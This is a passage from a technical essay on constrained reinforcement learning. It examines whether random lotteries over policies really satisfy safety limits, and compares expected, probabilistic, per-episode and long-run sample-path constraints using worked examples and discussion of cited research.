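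Despite the equal guarantees, Li and colleagues describe EpsMix as less conservative, because the policy it selects for an episode may have an expected reward below the threshold. StepMix may also select such a policy, if its coin toss counts as selecting one. Its two candidates differ at only one step, so tossing the coin before the episode would not change the distribution over runs, and the candidate that switches earlier may well be unsafe on its own. The more important difference is how much the two policies in each mixture differ from each other. EpsMix can replace the baseline for the whole episode, while StepMix randomizes over a single step, which will usually put less reward at risk. The experiment therefore compares two choices of policies to mix, and provides little evidence about the timing of the draw.

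### Whether the draw counts as part of the policy

Some recent work on safe learning treats the draw as part of the policy. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study algorithms that must satisfy "hard constraints" in every episode. "Hard" here means that the expected cost must be within the limit in each episode separately, with high probability. Before each episode, the algorithm S-OPS draws either a safe baseline or a policy that may break the limit, and follows it throughout. It chooses the baseline with probability

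$$\lambda=\frac{\hat c-d}{\hat c-c_0},$$

where $\hat c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the unproven policy's cost and $c_0$ is an upper bound on the baseline's. If $\hat c$ is already within the limit, $\lambda$ is zero. In the 10-step example, with "always slow" as the baseline and $\hat c=10$, the formula gives $\lambda=1/2$, which is the original 50/50 lottery.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of draw and proves that, with high probability, every policy the agent executes is safe. This can be true only if "policy" means the random choice between a safe policy and an unproven one, because the unproven policy may break the limit once the agent draws it.

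In these algorithms, the agent has to try a policy to learn whether it is safe, and drawing the policy at random lets it do so without breaking the expected limit. The agent can also bound the mixture's expected cost from bounds on its component policies' costs, without the visit counts it would need to construct the equivalent stationary policy. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses a similar mixture in its analysis to calculate how much weight the optimal policy can have before the mixture uses up the safe policy's margin. That weight grows as the estimates become more certain.

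A small margin makes this kind of safety expensive, because the agent has to keep returning to the baseline. Let $m$ be the baseline's margin below the limit and $M$ the largest margin that any policy has. Zuo and Stradi prove that the regret of S-OPS grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T/m$, ignoring other factors. Their new algorithm first searches for a policy with a margin of at least $M/2$, without breaking the expected limit, and then uses it as the baseline. This reduces the regret to the order of

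$$\frac{\sqrt T}{M}+\frac{1}{mM},$$

and they prove that no safe algorithm can improve on how this depends on $T$, $m$ and $M$, apart from logarithmic factors.

Lu and colleagues judge the policy that the agent deploys. They object that a mixture satisfies the constraint only on average over the random selection, while any single policy in it may violate the constraint badly. They consider this undesirable when safety is critical, and look for algorithms that return one stochastic policy instead.

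Replacing a lottery with a stationary policy removes the objection to the draw, but single runs can still exceed the limit. In the 10-step example, they do so less often, and by an average of 1.6 instead of 5. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make an objection that applies to both methods, which is that a policy can satisfy its constraint on average and still let a car run out of fuel or an agent come to harm in a single run.

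The choice between these views should depend on how many episodes' costs can offset each other. Suppose an operator has a budget of 600 for 100 independent episodes, each with an expected cost of 5. The 50/50 lottery exceeds the budget only if the agent draws "always fast" more than 60 times, which has a probability of 1.8%. If the agent instead flips a fair coin at every step, the probability of exceeding the budget is below one in a billion. Such an operator can reasonably count the draw as part of the policy. If there is only one episode, the realized cost matters most, and limiting the drawn policy's expected cost only partly substitutes for limiting the realized cost.

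### Stricter limits and their price

For episodes of finite length, several stricter rules can replace the limit on expected cost. The table gives the best policy under each rule in the 10-step example. "No memory" means the policy cannot use the step number or past actions.

| Rule | Best policy | Expected reward | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component must be feasible, no memory | "Always slow" | 0 | 0 |
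| Cost above 5 in at most 10% of episodes, lottery, no memory | "Always fast" with probability 0.1, otherwise "always slow" | 1 | 10 |
| Cost above 5 in at most 10% of episodes, toss at every step, no memory | Fast with probability 0.354 at each step | 3.5 | 10 |
| Cost above 5 in at most 10% of episodes, with memory | Five fast steps in 90% of episodes and ten in the rest | 5.5 | 10 |
| Cost never above 5, with memory | Five fast steps, then five slow | 5 | 5 |

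By the proof above, requiring every deterministic component to be feasible removes the lottery's whole advantage. This requirement halves the main reward in the example with left and right. Allowing the components to randomize at each state avoids the loss, but then the best component alone does at least as well as the lottery.

A limit on the probability of excess is less drastic. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train robots under such limits, such as a minimum probability of staying within a safe region for a whole episode. They note that a limit on expected cost can imply a probabilistic limit, although the two are not equivalent. If every unsafe step costs 1 and the expected cost is at most 0.1, at most 10% of episodes can contain an unsafe step. But a policy that takes ten unsafe steps in each of 5% of episodes, and none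 in the rest, meets that 10% limit with an expected cost of 0.5, five times the expected limit.

The table shows that this rule ignores further cost once an episode has exceeded the limit, so the best policy with memory goes fast ten times in the episodes where it may exceed the limit. The rule also has the same problem with the draw, because a probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. A lottery can therefore meet a 10% limit on the probability before the draw even if it includes a policy that is certain to exceed the cost limit.

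Small probabilities also take many runs to estimate. Mestres and colleagues guarantee a bound on the violation during training, but the number of runs required per update grows with the inverse square of the permitted sampling error. For an error of 0.01 and 99% confidence in each update, their formula requires at least 120,000 runs. They used the method to train movement skills for a humanoid robot and collision-free flight for a small drone, and both worked on the real machines without further training. They acknowledge that the implementation does not satisfy all the assumptions of the theory, so these trials are evidence that the method is practical but do not confirm the guarantee.

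To keep realized cost within the limit in every run, the agent has to know how much of its budget remains. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give an example much like the 10-step one. Going left brings reward and a unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. An agent with no memory can be sure of staying within the damage budget only by going right at once, which earns the least reward. If the remaining budget is part of the state, the agent can go left until the budget runs out and then go right.

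In larger problems, each action $a$ in state $s$ has a minimum budget $k(s,a)$ with which it is safe:

$$k(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[\,\text{damage}(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\Big].$$

Here damage is 1 if that transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers every next state with positive probability, and the minimum assumes the agent then acts as safely as it can. The agent may take any action whose minimum budget is no more than the budget it has left. Because the formula doesn't account for how likely each next state is, a one-in-a-million chance of an accident can rule out an otherwise excellent action.

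Randomization is no longer necessary when the accumulated cost must stay within the budget at every moment with probability one, as McMahan and Zhu require. They show that any random policy that satisfies this can be replaced by a deterministic one with memory that earns at least as much expected reward. At each point, the agent takes whichever of the random policy's possible actions leads to the highest expected reward. All of those actions were already safe, so the choice cannot push the cost over the budget.

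One drawback of enforcing the limit in every episode is lower reward. In the example with action A, suppose each use has reward 1 and cost 1, and the limit on cost is 2. Always using A earns 2 on average and meets the expected limit. An agent restricted to two uses of A per episode earns only $1+\tfrac12=1.5$ on average.

The problem also becomes harder to solve. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit) is a special case. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the number of distinct cost totals the agent may have to track. This number often stays manageable if costs are whole numbers or have only a few decimal places. Otherwise, McMahan and Zhu's approximation methods round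 the totals and allow slight overspending, which makes the problem tractable when the largest possible cost is not too great.

A strict budget can also make the optimal reward change abruptly. If the limit in the 10-step example falls from 5 to 4.99, the agent loses an entire fast step and earns 4 instead of 5. Under an expected limit, it would earn 4.99.

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, explain why mixing does not help under a strict constraint. In their model, the total of a second reward must reach a threshold even under the worst transitions that the agent's uncertainty allows. An agent could mix a risky action with a safe one and still reach the threshold on average, but whenever it takes the risky action, it may arrive at the next step in a position from which it can no longer guarantee the threshold. The strict constraint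 therefore excludes every action that could lead there, however rarely the agent takes it. In one of their examples, the best policy under the strict constraint earns 0, while a policy that only has to meet the threshold on average earns 1/2. Their algorithm tracks the remaining budget but enforces the threshold only on average, sometimes by randomizing between two actions.

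## Long-run average limits on one endless run

Suppose the agent in the 10-step example never stops. If it draws "always fast" or "always slow" at the start, with probability 1/2 each, its expected average cost per step is 1/2, but its actual average is either 1 or 0, however long it runs. If it tosses a fair coin at every step instead, its average cost approaches 1/2. After 10,000 steps, the average is within 0.01 of 1/2 in about 95% of runs.

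When episodes repeat, an unlucky draw affects only one episode, because a new policy is drawn for the next. In an endless run the policy is drawn only once, so no later draw can offset an unlucky one.

### Two meanings of a long-run limit

Write

$$\bar c_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)$$

for the average cost over the first $T$ steps of a run. A limit $d$ on the long-run average can mean either of these:

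$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\bar c_T]\le d,\qquad \Pr\Big(\limsup_{T\to\infty}\bar c_T\le d\Big)=1.$$

The left one is the expected constraint and the right one is the sample-path constraint. The limsup is the highest level the average keeps coming back to, which matters because some policies make the average swing up and down forever. If costs are bounded, a policy that meets the sample-path constraint also meets the expected one, but the lottery above shows that the converse is false.

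The sample-path constraint is still weaker than the strict budgets for finite episodes because no finite stretch of the run affects the long-run average. An agent may use 1 unit per step for ten million steps if it later brings the average down.

Whether a stationary policy meets both constraints depends on its recurrent classes. A recurrent class is a set of states that a run never leaves once it enters, and in which it keeps revisiting every state. *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) gives a standard result for policies in a finite model that have a single recurrent class, which the run is sure to reach. Under such a policy, the share of time the run spends on each state-action pair converges to its expected value with probability one. This happens because the process starts afresh whenever it returns to a chosen state in the class, so the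 run splits into independent cycles with the same distribution, and the law of large numbers applies to them.

In the models that Beutler and Ross studied, every stationary policy has just one recurrent class. They call their constraint a "hard limit" on the time average, although formally it limits only the expected average. Their optimal policy, which is either deterministic or tosses a biased coin at every step, stays within the limit on almost every run. Any policy that satisfies the sample-path constraint also satisfies the expected one, so their policy is optimal under both.

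A lottery does worse in the same models. The average cost of a run converges to that of the component policy the agent drew, so the lottery meets the sample-path constraint only if every component policy meets the limit by itself. As with finite episodes, this requirement removes the lottery's advantage.

Recent work on learning still uses lotteries for endless runs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies an agent that learns from a simulator and must keep the long-run average of a second reward above a minimum. The algorithm returns a lottery from which the agent draws one deterministic policy and follows it forever. The paper proves a guarantee of "strict feasibility", which means that the lottery's expected average meets the minimum without the small shortfall allowed in the relaxed version, but the average on a single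 run can still stay below the minimum forever.

### Staying or switching

A two-state model illustrates the trade-off of randomizing at each state on a single run. The agent starts in state 1 and can stay or switch states at every step. Each step in state 1 has a cost of 1, and choosing to stay there earns a reward of 1. All other costs and rewards are zero, and the average cost may not exceed 1/2. Each unit of reward comes with a unit of cost, so no policy whose expected average cost is within the limit can earn more than 1/2 on average.

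The agent can reach this maximum with a lottery, drawing "remain in state 1" or "move to state 2 for good" with probability 1/2 each, which gives an expected reward and an expected cost of 1/2. However, each run has a long-run average cost of either 1 or 0.

The earlier conversion formula cannot fix this. Averaged over the draw, the agent spends half its time staying in state 1 and half staying in state 2, and the share of steps on which it switches is zero. Dividing each action's share by the total for its state gives the policy "always stay". Under this policy, an agent that starts in state 1 remains there at a cost of 1 per step. The formula's proof uses discounting to show that only one table of visits fits the policy. Without discounting, many tables fit "always stay" because it has two recurrent classes.

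Now let the agent switch with probability $\varepsilon$ in either state. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero the run keeps moving between the states and spends half its time in each, so its average cost converges to 1/2 with probability one. In state 1 it earns a reward on every step except those on which it switches, so its average reward is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}.$$

This approaches 1/2 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but at $\varepsilon=0$ the agent never leaves state 1 and the cost jumps to 1.

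No stationary policy reaches an average reward of 1/2, even with unequal switching probabilities and even under the expected constraint. If the agent switches with probability $p$ in state 1 and $q$ in state 2, both positive, it spends a share $q/(p+q)$ of its time in state 1. The limit requires $q\le p$, so the average reward is at most $(1-p)/2$. With $p=0$ the agent breaks the limit, and with $q=0$ it ends up in state 2 and earns nothing.

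| Policy | Expected average reward | Long-run average cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery over "remain in state 1" and "move to state 2 for good" | 1/2 | 1 or 0 |
| Switch with probability $\varepsilon$ in both states | $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1/2 |
| Switch at every step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Move to state 2 for good | 0 | 0 |

The policy with $\varepsilon$ in effect repeats the lottery every $1/(2\varepsilon)$ steps on average. Switching states with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step is the same as choosing the next state by a fair coin toss with probability $2\varepsilon$ and staying put otherwise. The agent loses one reward each time it moves out of state 1.

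Rare switching also means that the average takes longer to settle. For large $T$, the standard deviation of $\bar c_T$ is about

$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon\,T}},$$

because a small $\varepsilon$ makes neighbouring steps almost always alike.

| $\varepsilon$ | Average reward | Average length of a stay | Steps until the standard deviation falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2,500 |
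| 0.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 22,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 100 | 247,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.4995 | 1,000 | about 2.5 million |

Every row meets the sample-path constraint, which does not limit how long the average takes to converge. After 10,000 steps, the average has a standard deviation of 0.005 in the first row and 0.16 in the last.

An agent that does not have to be stationary can reach 1/2 on its run without randomizing if it alternates between the states, staying for 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on. *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) gives this schedule for the same transitions.

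### Why stationary policies may only come close

In the example, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Ross and Varadarajan (1989) call such models communicating in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*. They proved that if any policy meets the sample-path constraint in a communicating model, some stationary policy meets it with a reward arbitrarily close to the best possible. They also showed how to construct these policies by linear programming.

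A short argument shows where the small loss comes from when some policy costs strictly less than the limit. Let $x^*$ be the optimal table of long-run shares of time, and let $z$ be another table that meets the limit and uses every action in every state. The mixture

$$(1-\delta)\,x^*+\delta z$$

satisfies the balance equations and the limit. For any $\delta$ above zero, the conversion formula turns it into a stationary policy that sometimes takes every action in every state. Such a policy can travel between any two states, so it has a single recurrent class, and almost every run has the average cost that the table gives. The lost reward is proportional to $\delta$.

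With $\delta=0$ the policy may have several separate recurrent classes, as "always stay" does. In the two-state example, giving each of the four state-action pairs a share of 1/4 in $z$ produces the policy with $\varepsilon=\delta/2$. When every deterministic policy has a single recurrent class, there are no separate classes to connect, and Ross and Varadarajan show that some stationary policy is exactly optimal.

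They also note that under the expected constraint there may be no stationary policy that is even nearly optimal. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. In its example, an agent wants to reach a goal while keeping the probability of ending in a forbidden state below a limit. At each step it can wait or try. A try leaves it where it is with probability 0.9, and otherwise takes it to the forbidden state with probability $\beta$ or to the goal with probability $1-\beta$. Once it reaches either state, it stays there. If each step at the goal earns 1, the long-run average reward is the probability of reaching the goal, so this is a constrained problem with long-run averages.

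Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the limit is 9%. A stationary policy that tries with any positive probability at each step will keep trying until it leaves, so it ends in the forbidden state with probability 10%. The only stationary policy within the limit never tries, so it never reaches the goal. A lottery that draws "keep trying" with probability 0.9 and "never try" otherwise has a 9% chance of ending in the forbidden state and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. As $\beta$ approaches zero, with the limit set at $\beta(1-\beta)$, the lottery's advantage approaches 100 percentage points.

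A sample-path constraint would close this gap by excluding the lottery. If each step in the forbidden state costs 1, a run's average cost is either 0 or 1, so any limit below 1 rules out even one attempt to reach the goal. Stationary policies then do as well as any others, but the agent never reaches the goal. The constraint is much better suited to costs that build up over a run, such as energy use, than to a single irreversible accident whose probability the user is willing to accept.

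Many models contain moves that the agent cannot undo. Ross and Varadarajan (1991), in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, extended their result to all models with finitely many states and actions. They showed that if at least one policy meets the sample-path constraint, a nearly optimal stationary policy exists. Their proof divides the states into maximal recurrent classes, in which a run can circulate forever, and transient states, which every run eventually leaves for good. Each run must satisfy the limit in whichever class it ends up in, so low costs in one class cannot offset high costs in another. The agent can therefore solve the constrained problem within each class and then choose which classes to aim for.

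### When one branch pays for another

Under an expected constraint, costs on one branch affect what the agent may do on another, and this can happen even if the agent never randomizes. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives an example in which the only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal from every state it can reach. Most methods for solving MDPs rely on it to work backwards from later decisions to earlier ones.

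*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives a numerical example. From the starting state, the process moves with probability 1/2 into chain 1, a closed group of states where the agent earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, where the agent makes its only decision. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, which pays \$10 per step. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, which pays \$20 per step, but the agent spends 10% of its time there in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%.

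If the agent plans to choose $b$, the expected share is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 0.2+\tfrac12\cdot 0.1=0.15,$$

which breaks the limit. The optimal policy therefore chooses $a$. Yet an agent that starts at $y$ should choose $b$, because a 10% share is within the limit and the pay is twice as high. In the original problem, the agent at $y$ gives up half its income to offset bad states in chain 1, which it can no longer enter.

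Chong and colleagues preserve a version of Bellman's principle by changing the limit during the run. For the overall share to stay at 12.5%, the share after reaching $y$ can be at most $2\cdot 0.125-0.2=0.05$. The original policy is optimal at $y$ under this tighter limit. The rule is mathematically consistent, but it may require two agents in the same state with identical prospects to act differently because of branches that neither will reach.

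The adjustment can also make a limit absurdly loose. In another of their examples, a person has a tiny chance of winning a jackpot and wants the expected share of time spent broke to stay below 30%. Without the jackpot, a careful life has a share of 20%, and buying a yacht would raise it to 40%. If the jackpot has a probability of 1%, a winner who squanders everything and is broke all the time raises the overall share to only

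$$0.01\cdot 1+0.99\cdot 0.2=0.208.$$

The constraint forbids the yacht in the likely case but does not restrict the winner. The same arithmetic applies when a policy lottery assigns a small probability to a component policy that far exceeds the limit.

Sample-path constraints avoid both problems. A policy that meets the limit on almost every run from the start also meets it on almost every run from any state it reaches with positive probability, because the finite stretch of costs before that state does not change the long-run average. The limit at $y$ is therefore still 12.5%, and the jackpot winner faces the same 30% limit as everybody else.

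Haviv's own example shows a drawback of this consistency. Half of all runs enter chain 1, where the share of bad states is 20% whatever the agent does, so no policy meets a sample-path limit of 12.5%. Chong and colleagues propose to constrain only what the decision can affect. They would apply the limit separately to chains 2 and 3 and exempt chain 1, and the agent would then choose $b$. This is a sensible way to judge the choice at $y$, but it would be the wrong rule if 12.5% were a physical limit, because runs in chain 1 would still exceed it.

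### Transmission budgets for sensors

Sun and Pappas apply a lottery to an endless scheduling problem in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, from September 2026. A scheduler keeps a remote receiver informed about several changing sources, such as machines that can be safe or hazardous. At most one of $K$ sensors can transmit in each time slot. The scheduler minimizes the average cost of acting on wrong estimates, which can be higher for mistaking a hazard for safety than for the opposite error. One budget limits the share of slots with any transmission, and each sensor also has its own budget.

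An optimal scheduler needs only one random draw, at time 1, among at most $K+1$ options. Each option is a deterministic policy together with one of its recurrent classes. The class must be specified because a deterministic scheduler may stop updating a source forever. The receiver then keeps its last estimate of that source, and the long-run costs can depend on that estimate. After the draw, the scheduler steers the system into the chosen class, which is possible from any state because the model is communicating, and then follows the policy. The steering takes finitely many slots on almost every run and does not affect the long-run averages.

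All the budgets are limits on expected averages. If option $i$ has probability $q_i$ and uses sensor $k$ in a share $f_{k,i}$ of slots, the sensor's budget $F_k$ requires only

$$\sum_i q_i f_{k,i}\le F_k.$$

On the run that occurs, the sensor's share converges to the $f_{k,i}$ of the option that the scheduler drew.

In the numerical example, two sensors monitor three sources. Sensor 1 succeeds in 90% of its transmissions but delivers one slot late, while sensor 2 delivers at once but succeeds in only 55%. The overall budget is 0.5, and the sensors' budgets are 0.35 and 0.30. Sun and Pappas report that no deterministic policy is both optimal for the penalized problem and exactly on the overall budget, so the optimal policy has to randomize. If the scheduler randomizes by drawing one deterministic policy for the whole run, at least one of the policies it might draw must transmit in more than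 half of all slots, and a run that draws that policy stays over budget forever.

The budgets do give some protection. By Markov's inequality, sensor 2 can have a long-run share of 60% or more in at most half of all runs and can transmit in every slot in at most 30% of them. The rule of one transmission per slot holds on every run because the scheduler has no action that would break it.

For a battery this may not be enough. Suppose sensor 2 can recharge fast enough to transmit in 30% of slots, and the lottery uses it in either 45% or 15% of slots, with equal probability. The expected share is exactly 30%, but in half of all runs the battery drains by 0.15 transmissions per slot, and a reserve of 10,000 transmissions runs out after about 67,000 slots. A run can also exceed a budget that is not fully used on average. At the optimum, sensor 1 has an expected share of 0.20 and a budget of 0.35,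 but a lottery could produce this average by using the sensor in 40% of slots in half of all runs and never in the others.

Sun and Pappas describe a simple scheduler that can be used to fix this problem in their model. It ignores the state, activates each sensor with a small probability and otherwise idles. It stays strictly within every budget and can move the system between any two states, so its table of long-run shares can serve as $z$ in the argument above. Mixing a small share $\delta$ of this table into the optimal one gives a scheduler that randomizes in every slot and meets every budget on almost every run. The extra cost is $\delta$ times the difference between the simple scheduler's cost and the optimum. A very small $\delta$ can still leave a sensor over budget for long stretches, as in the two-state example, so battery size limits how close to the optimum the scheduler can safely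 get.

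## Why learning algorithms often return a lottery

Sun and Pappas could compute an optimal scheduler because they knew the transition probabilities. Learning algorithms usually don't know these probabilities and improve a policy step by step. For constrained problems, the standard training method produces a long series of policies that can be good on average even if each one is bad. The simplest way to obtain that average is to draw one policy at random before each episode.

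### A price that overshoots

Primal-dual training replaces the limit on cost with a price per unit of cost, the multiplier $\lambda$, and keeps adjusting it. The training objective is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

Every round has two steps. The algorithm looks for a policy with a high $L$ at the current price, which is an ordinary MDP where each step earns $r-\lambda c$. It then changes the price according to how far that policy missed the limit:

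$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,\big(V_c(\pi_t)-d\big)\big\}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises after a policy whose cost exceeds the limit and falls after one whose cost is below it. The step size $\eta$ determines how much the multiplier changes.

In the 10-step example, the limit is 5 and the agent does best to go fast whenever the price is below 1. With $\eta=0.06$ and a starting price of zero, training goes as follows:

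| Round | Multiplier | Best policy at that price | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | "Always fast" | 10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | "Always fast" | 10 |
| 3 | 0.6 | "Always fast" | 10 |
| 4 | 0.9 | "Always fast" | 10 |
| 5 | 1.2 | "Always slow" | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | "Always fast" | 10 |
| 7 | 1.2 | "Always slow" | 0 |

From round 4 on, the algorithm alternates between the two policies. A smaller step size keeps the price closer to 1, but the algorithm still switches between a policy with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 0.

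Solving a whole MDP in every round takes a lot of computation, so many algorithms only adjust the previous policy a little. Chen and colleagues prove that one policy update per price change is enough for the average to converge at nearly the same rate. The policies then change more smoothly, but they can still oscillate. The price rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit, and the policy overshoots.

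Lu and colleagues show this in a test with two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1, and the second earns 1 on a separate reward that must average at least 0.7, so the best policy chooses the first action with probability 0.3. They ran an older primal-dual method, NPG-PD, for 1,000 rounds, and its policies kept oscillating.

### What the average guarantees

The average over all rounds behaves much better than the last policy, because the multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations. Each round adds $\eta$ times the excess cost, and the floor at zero can only push the total up. Starting from $\lambda_1=0$, this gives

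$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_c(\pi_t)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess shrinks as the number of rounds grows. After 100 rounds in the example, the algorithm has produced "always fast" 52 times and "always slow" 48 times, for an average cost of 5.2. After 1,000 rounds the counts are 502 and 498, and the average cost is 5.02.

The average reward is also close to the optimum. At its own price, each $\pi_t$ has at least as high an $L$ as the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Since $\pi^*$ stays within the limit and the price is never negative, its $L$ is at least $V_r(\pi^*)$. Rearranging and averaging over the rounds gives

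$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_r(\pi_t)\;\ge\;V_r(\pi^*)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t\,\big(V_c(\pi_t)-d\big).$$

The last term can be negative, but squaring the update rule shows that it is at least $-\eta G^2/2$, where $G$ is the largest amount by which any policy misses the limit. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, both errors shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) extends the argument to algorithms that update the policy only approximately, and bounds the errors in terms of how well the policy updates and the price updates each perform over all of training.

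These bounds apply to averages of expected rewards and costs over the stored policies, not to the last policy alone. A lottery that draws each stored policy with probability $1/T$ has expected reward and cost equal to those averages. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) uses such a uniform draw to bound constraint violation in problems with long-run averages.

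The stored policies need not be deterministic. Algorithms that adjust a policy gradually usually store action probabilities, so the agent draws a policy before the episode and then an action at every step. Suppose the 10-step lottery chooses with equal probability between a policy that goes fast with probability 0.2 at each step and one that goes fast with probability 0.8. The expected cost is still 5. Drawing the policy contributes 9 to the variance of the cost and drawing the actions contributes 1.6, for a total of 10.6. The variance is 25 for the lottery over deterministic policies and 2.5 for a fair coin at every step.

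### From matching an expert to meeting a limit

Learning algorithms returned lotteries before researchers applied them to problems with constraints. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng trained an agent to match an expert on a set of features, such as how often a simulated car drives in each lane. Their algorithm repeatedly looked for a reward function under which the expert outperformed every policy found so far, trained a new policy on it, and added that policy to a list. A lottery over the list matched the expert even if no single policy did.

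Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) treated apprenticeship learning as a repeated game. In each round of their algorithm, MWAL, an opponent puts more weight on the features where the agent does worst relative to the expert, and the agent responds with the best policy for those weights. The output is again a lottery over the policies from all rounds. A year later, Syed and colleagues converted this kind of lottery into a single stationary policy.

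Constrained training has the same structure, with the multipliers as the opponent. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) uses this structure to learn from recorded data alone. In each round, the algorithm trains a deterministic policy with the current multipliers, estimates its reward and constraint values from the same data, and adjusts the multipliers. It stops when upper and lower bounds on the value of the game are close.

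They tested it on a simulated racing car with about 1,500 recorded drives. They limited braking and distance from the lane centre to 75% of the levels of an agent trained without constraints. The lottery met both limits and did about as well on the main objective as an unconstrained agent. This is good evidence for the lottery as a whole, but not for the individual policies in it.

Le and colleagues suggest that users who want one deterministic policy can compare the estimated rewards and costs of the stored policies and pick the best one. Whether this works depends on which policies training produced. In the 10-step example, the only stored policy within the limit is "always slow", which earns nothing.

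### Averaging policies is not averaging probabilities

Papers on this subject often write the output as

$$\bar\pi=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t,$$

which looks like an instruction to average the action probabilities in each state. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, warn that the guarantee fails under that reading, because expected return is neither convex nor concave in the action probabilities.

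Averaging action probabilities earned less than the lottery in the earlier room with two buttons, but it can also earn more. Suppose the agent reaches a second door only by opening a first one, and earns 1 by opening the first and leaving the second shut. "Always open" and "never open" both earn nothing, so any lottery over them also earns nothing. Averaging their action probabilities equally gives a policy that opens each door with probability 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average.

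Kitamura and colleagues conclude that this error invalidates the results of Le and colleagues and of two other papers. For Le and colleagues, at least, the conclusion goes too far. They define the execution of a mixture as drawing one policy and then following it, and under that definition expected rewards and costs do average linearly. Their guarantee holds for the lottery but not for a policy with averaged probabilities. (Kitamura and colleagues have since withdrawn their paper's main result because of a mistake in another proof, which does not affect the point about averaging.)

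Averaging the parameters of neural networks is no safer. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) gives an example in which two policies both satisfy a constraint, but the policy with parameters halfway between theirs violates it.

### The price of storing every policy

A lottery over all training rounds requires storing the policy from every round. Storing 1,000 networks of a billion parameters each takes four terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

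After training, most of the policies may be unnecessary. If the expected reward and costs of each stored policy are known, a linear program can choose new weights that do at least as well as the uniform lottery. With $m$ limits on cost, it needs at most $m+1$ policies, for the same reason that three were always enough for Wu and Rus's medical controller. In the 10-step example, the 1,000 stored policies reduce to two. But the program relies on estimates, so it tends to favour policies whose performance is overestimated. The other objection to lotteries also still applies, because the guarantee holds only before the draw.

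In practice, users often deploy the last policy instead of the lottery. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* as giving up theoretical guarantees for ease of implementation. The proof covers the lottery but not the last policy, which may come from any point in the oscillation.

One remedy is to use the conversion formula to turn the lottery into a single stationary policy. This is routine in a small model with known transition probabilities. When the states are camera images, there are too many to list, and the agent may never see the same one twice. One can instead run the lottery many times, record the states and actions, and train a new network to predict the action from the state. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, this network would reproduce the conversion formula, because the formula gives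 the share of visits to each state on which the lottery takes each action. In practice, small errors can lead the agent into states that the lottery rarely visits, where the network has had little training, so the network's expected cost has to be measured again.

### Training towards a single policy

The alternative is to stop the swing, so that the last policy is itself close to optimal. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence. A common approach is to add a bonus for randomness to the objective, namely the entropy of the agent's action probabilities multiplied by a small weight $\tau$. In the 10-step example, the best policy at price $\lambda$ then goes fast at each step with probability

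$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}.$$

The policy now changes smoothly with $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ it is a fair coin toss, which is optimal. With $\tau=0.1$ and the same step size as in the table, the expected cost in the first eight rounds is 10, 10, 9.8, 7.5, 4.0, 5.5, 4.8 and 5.1, and it then settles at 5.

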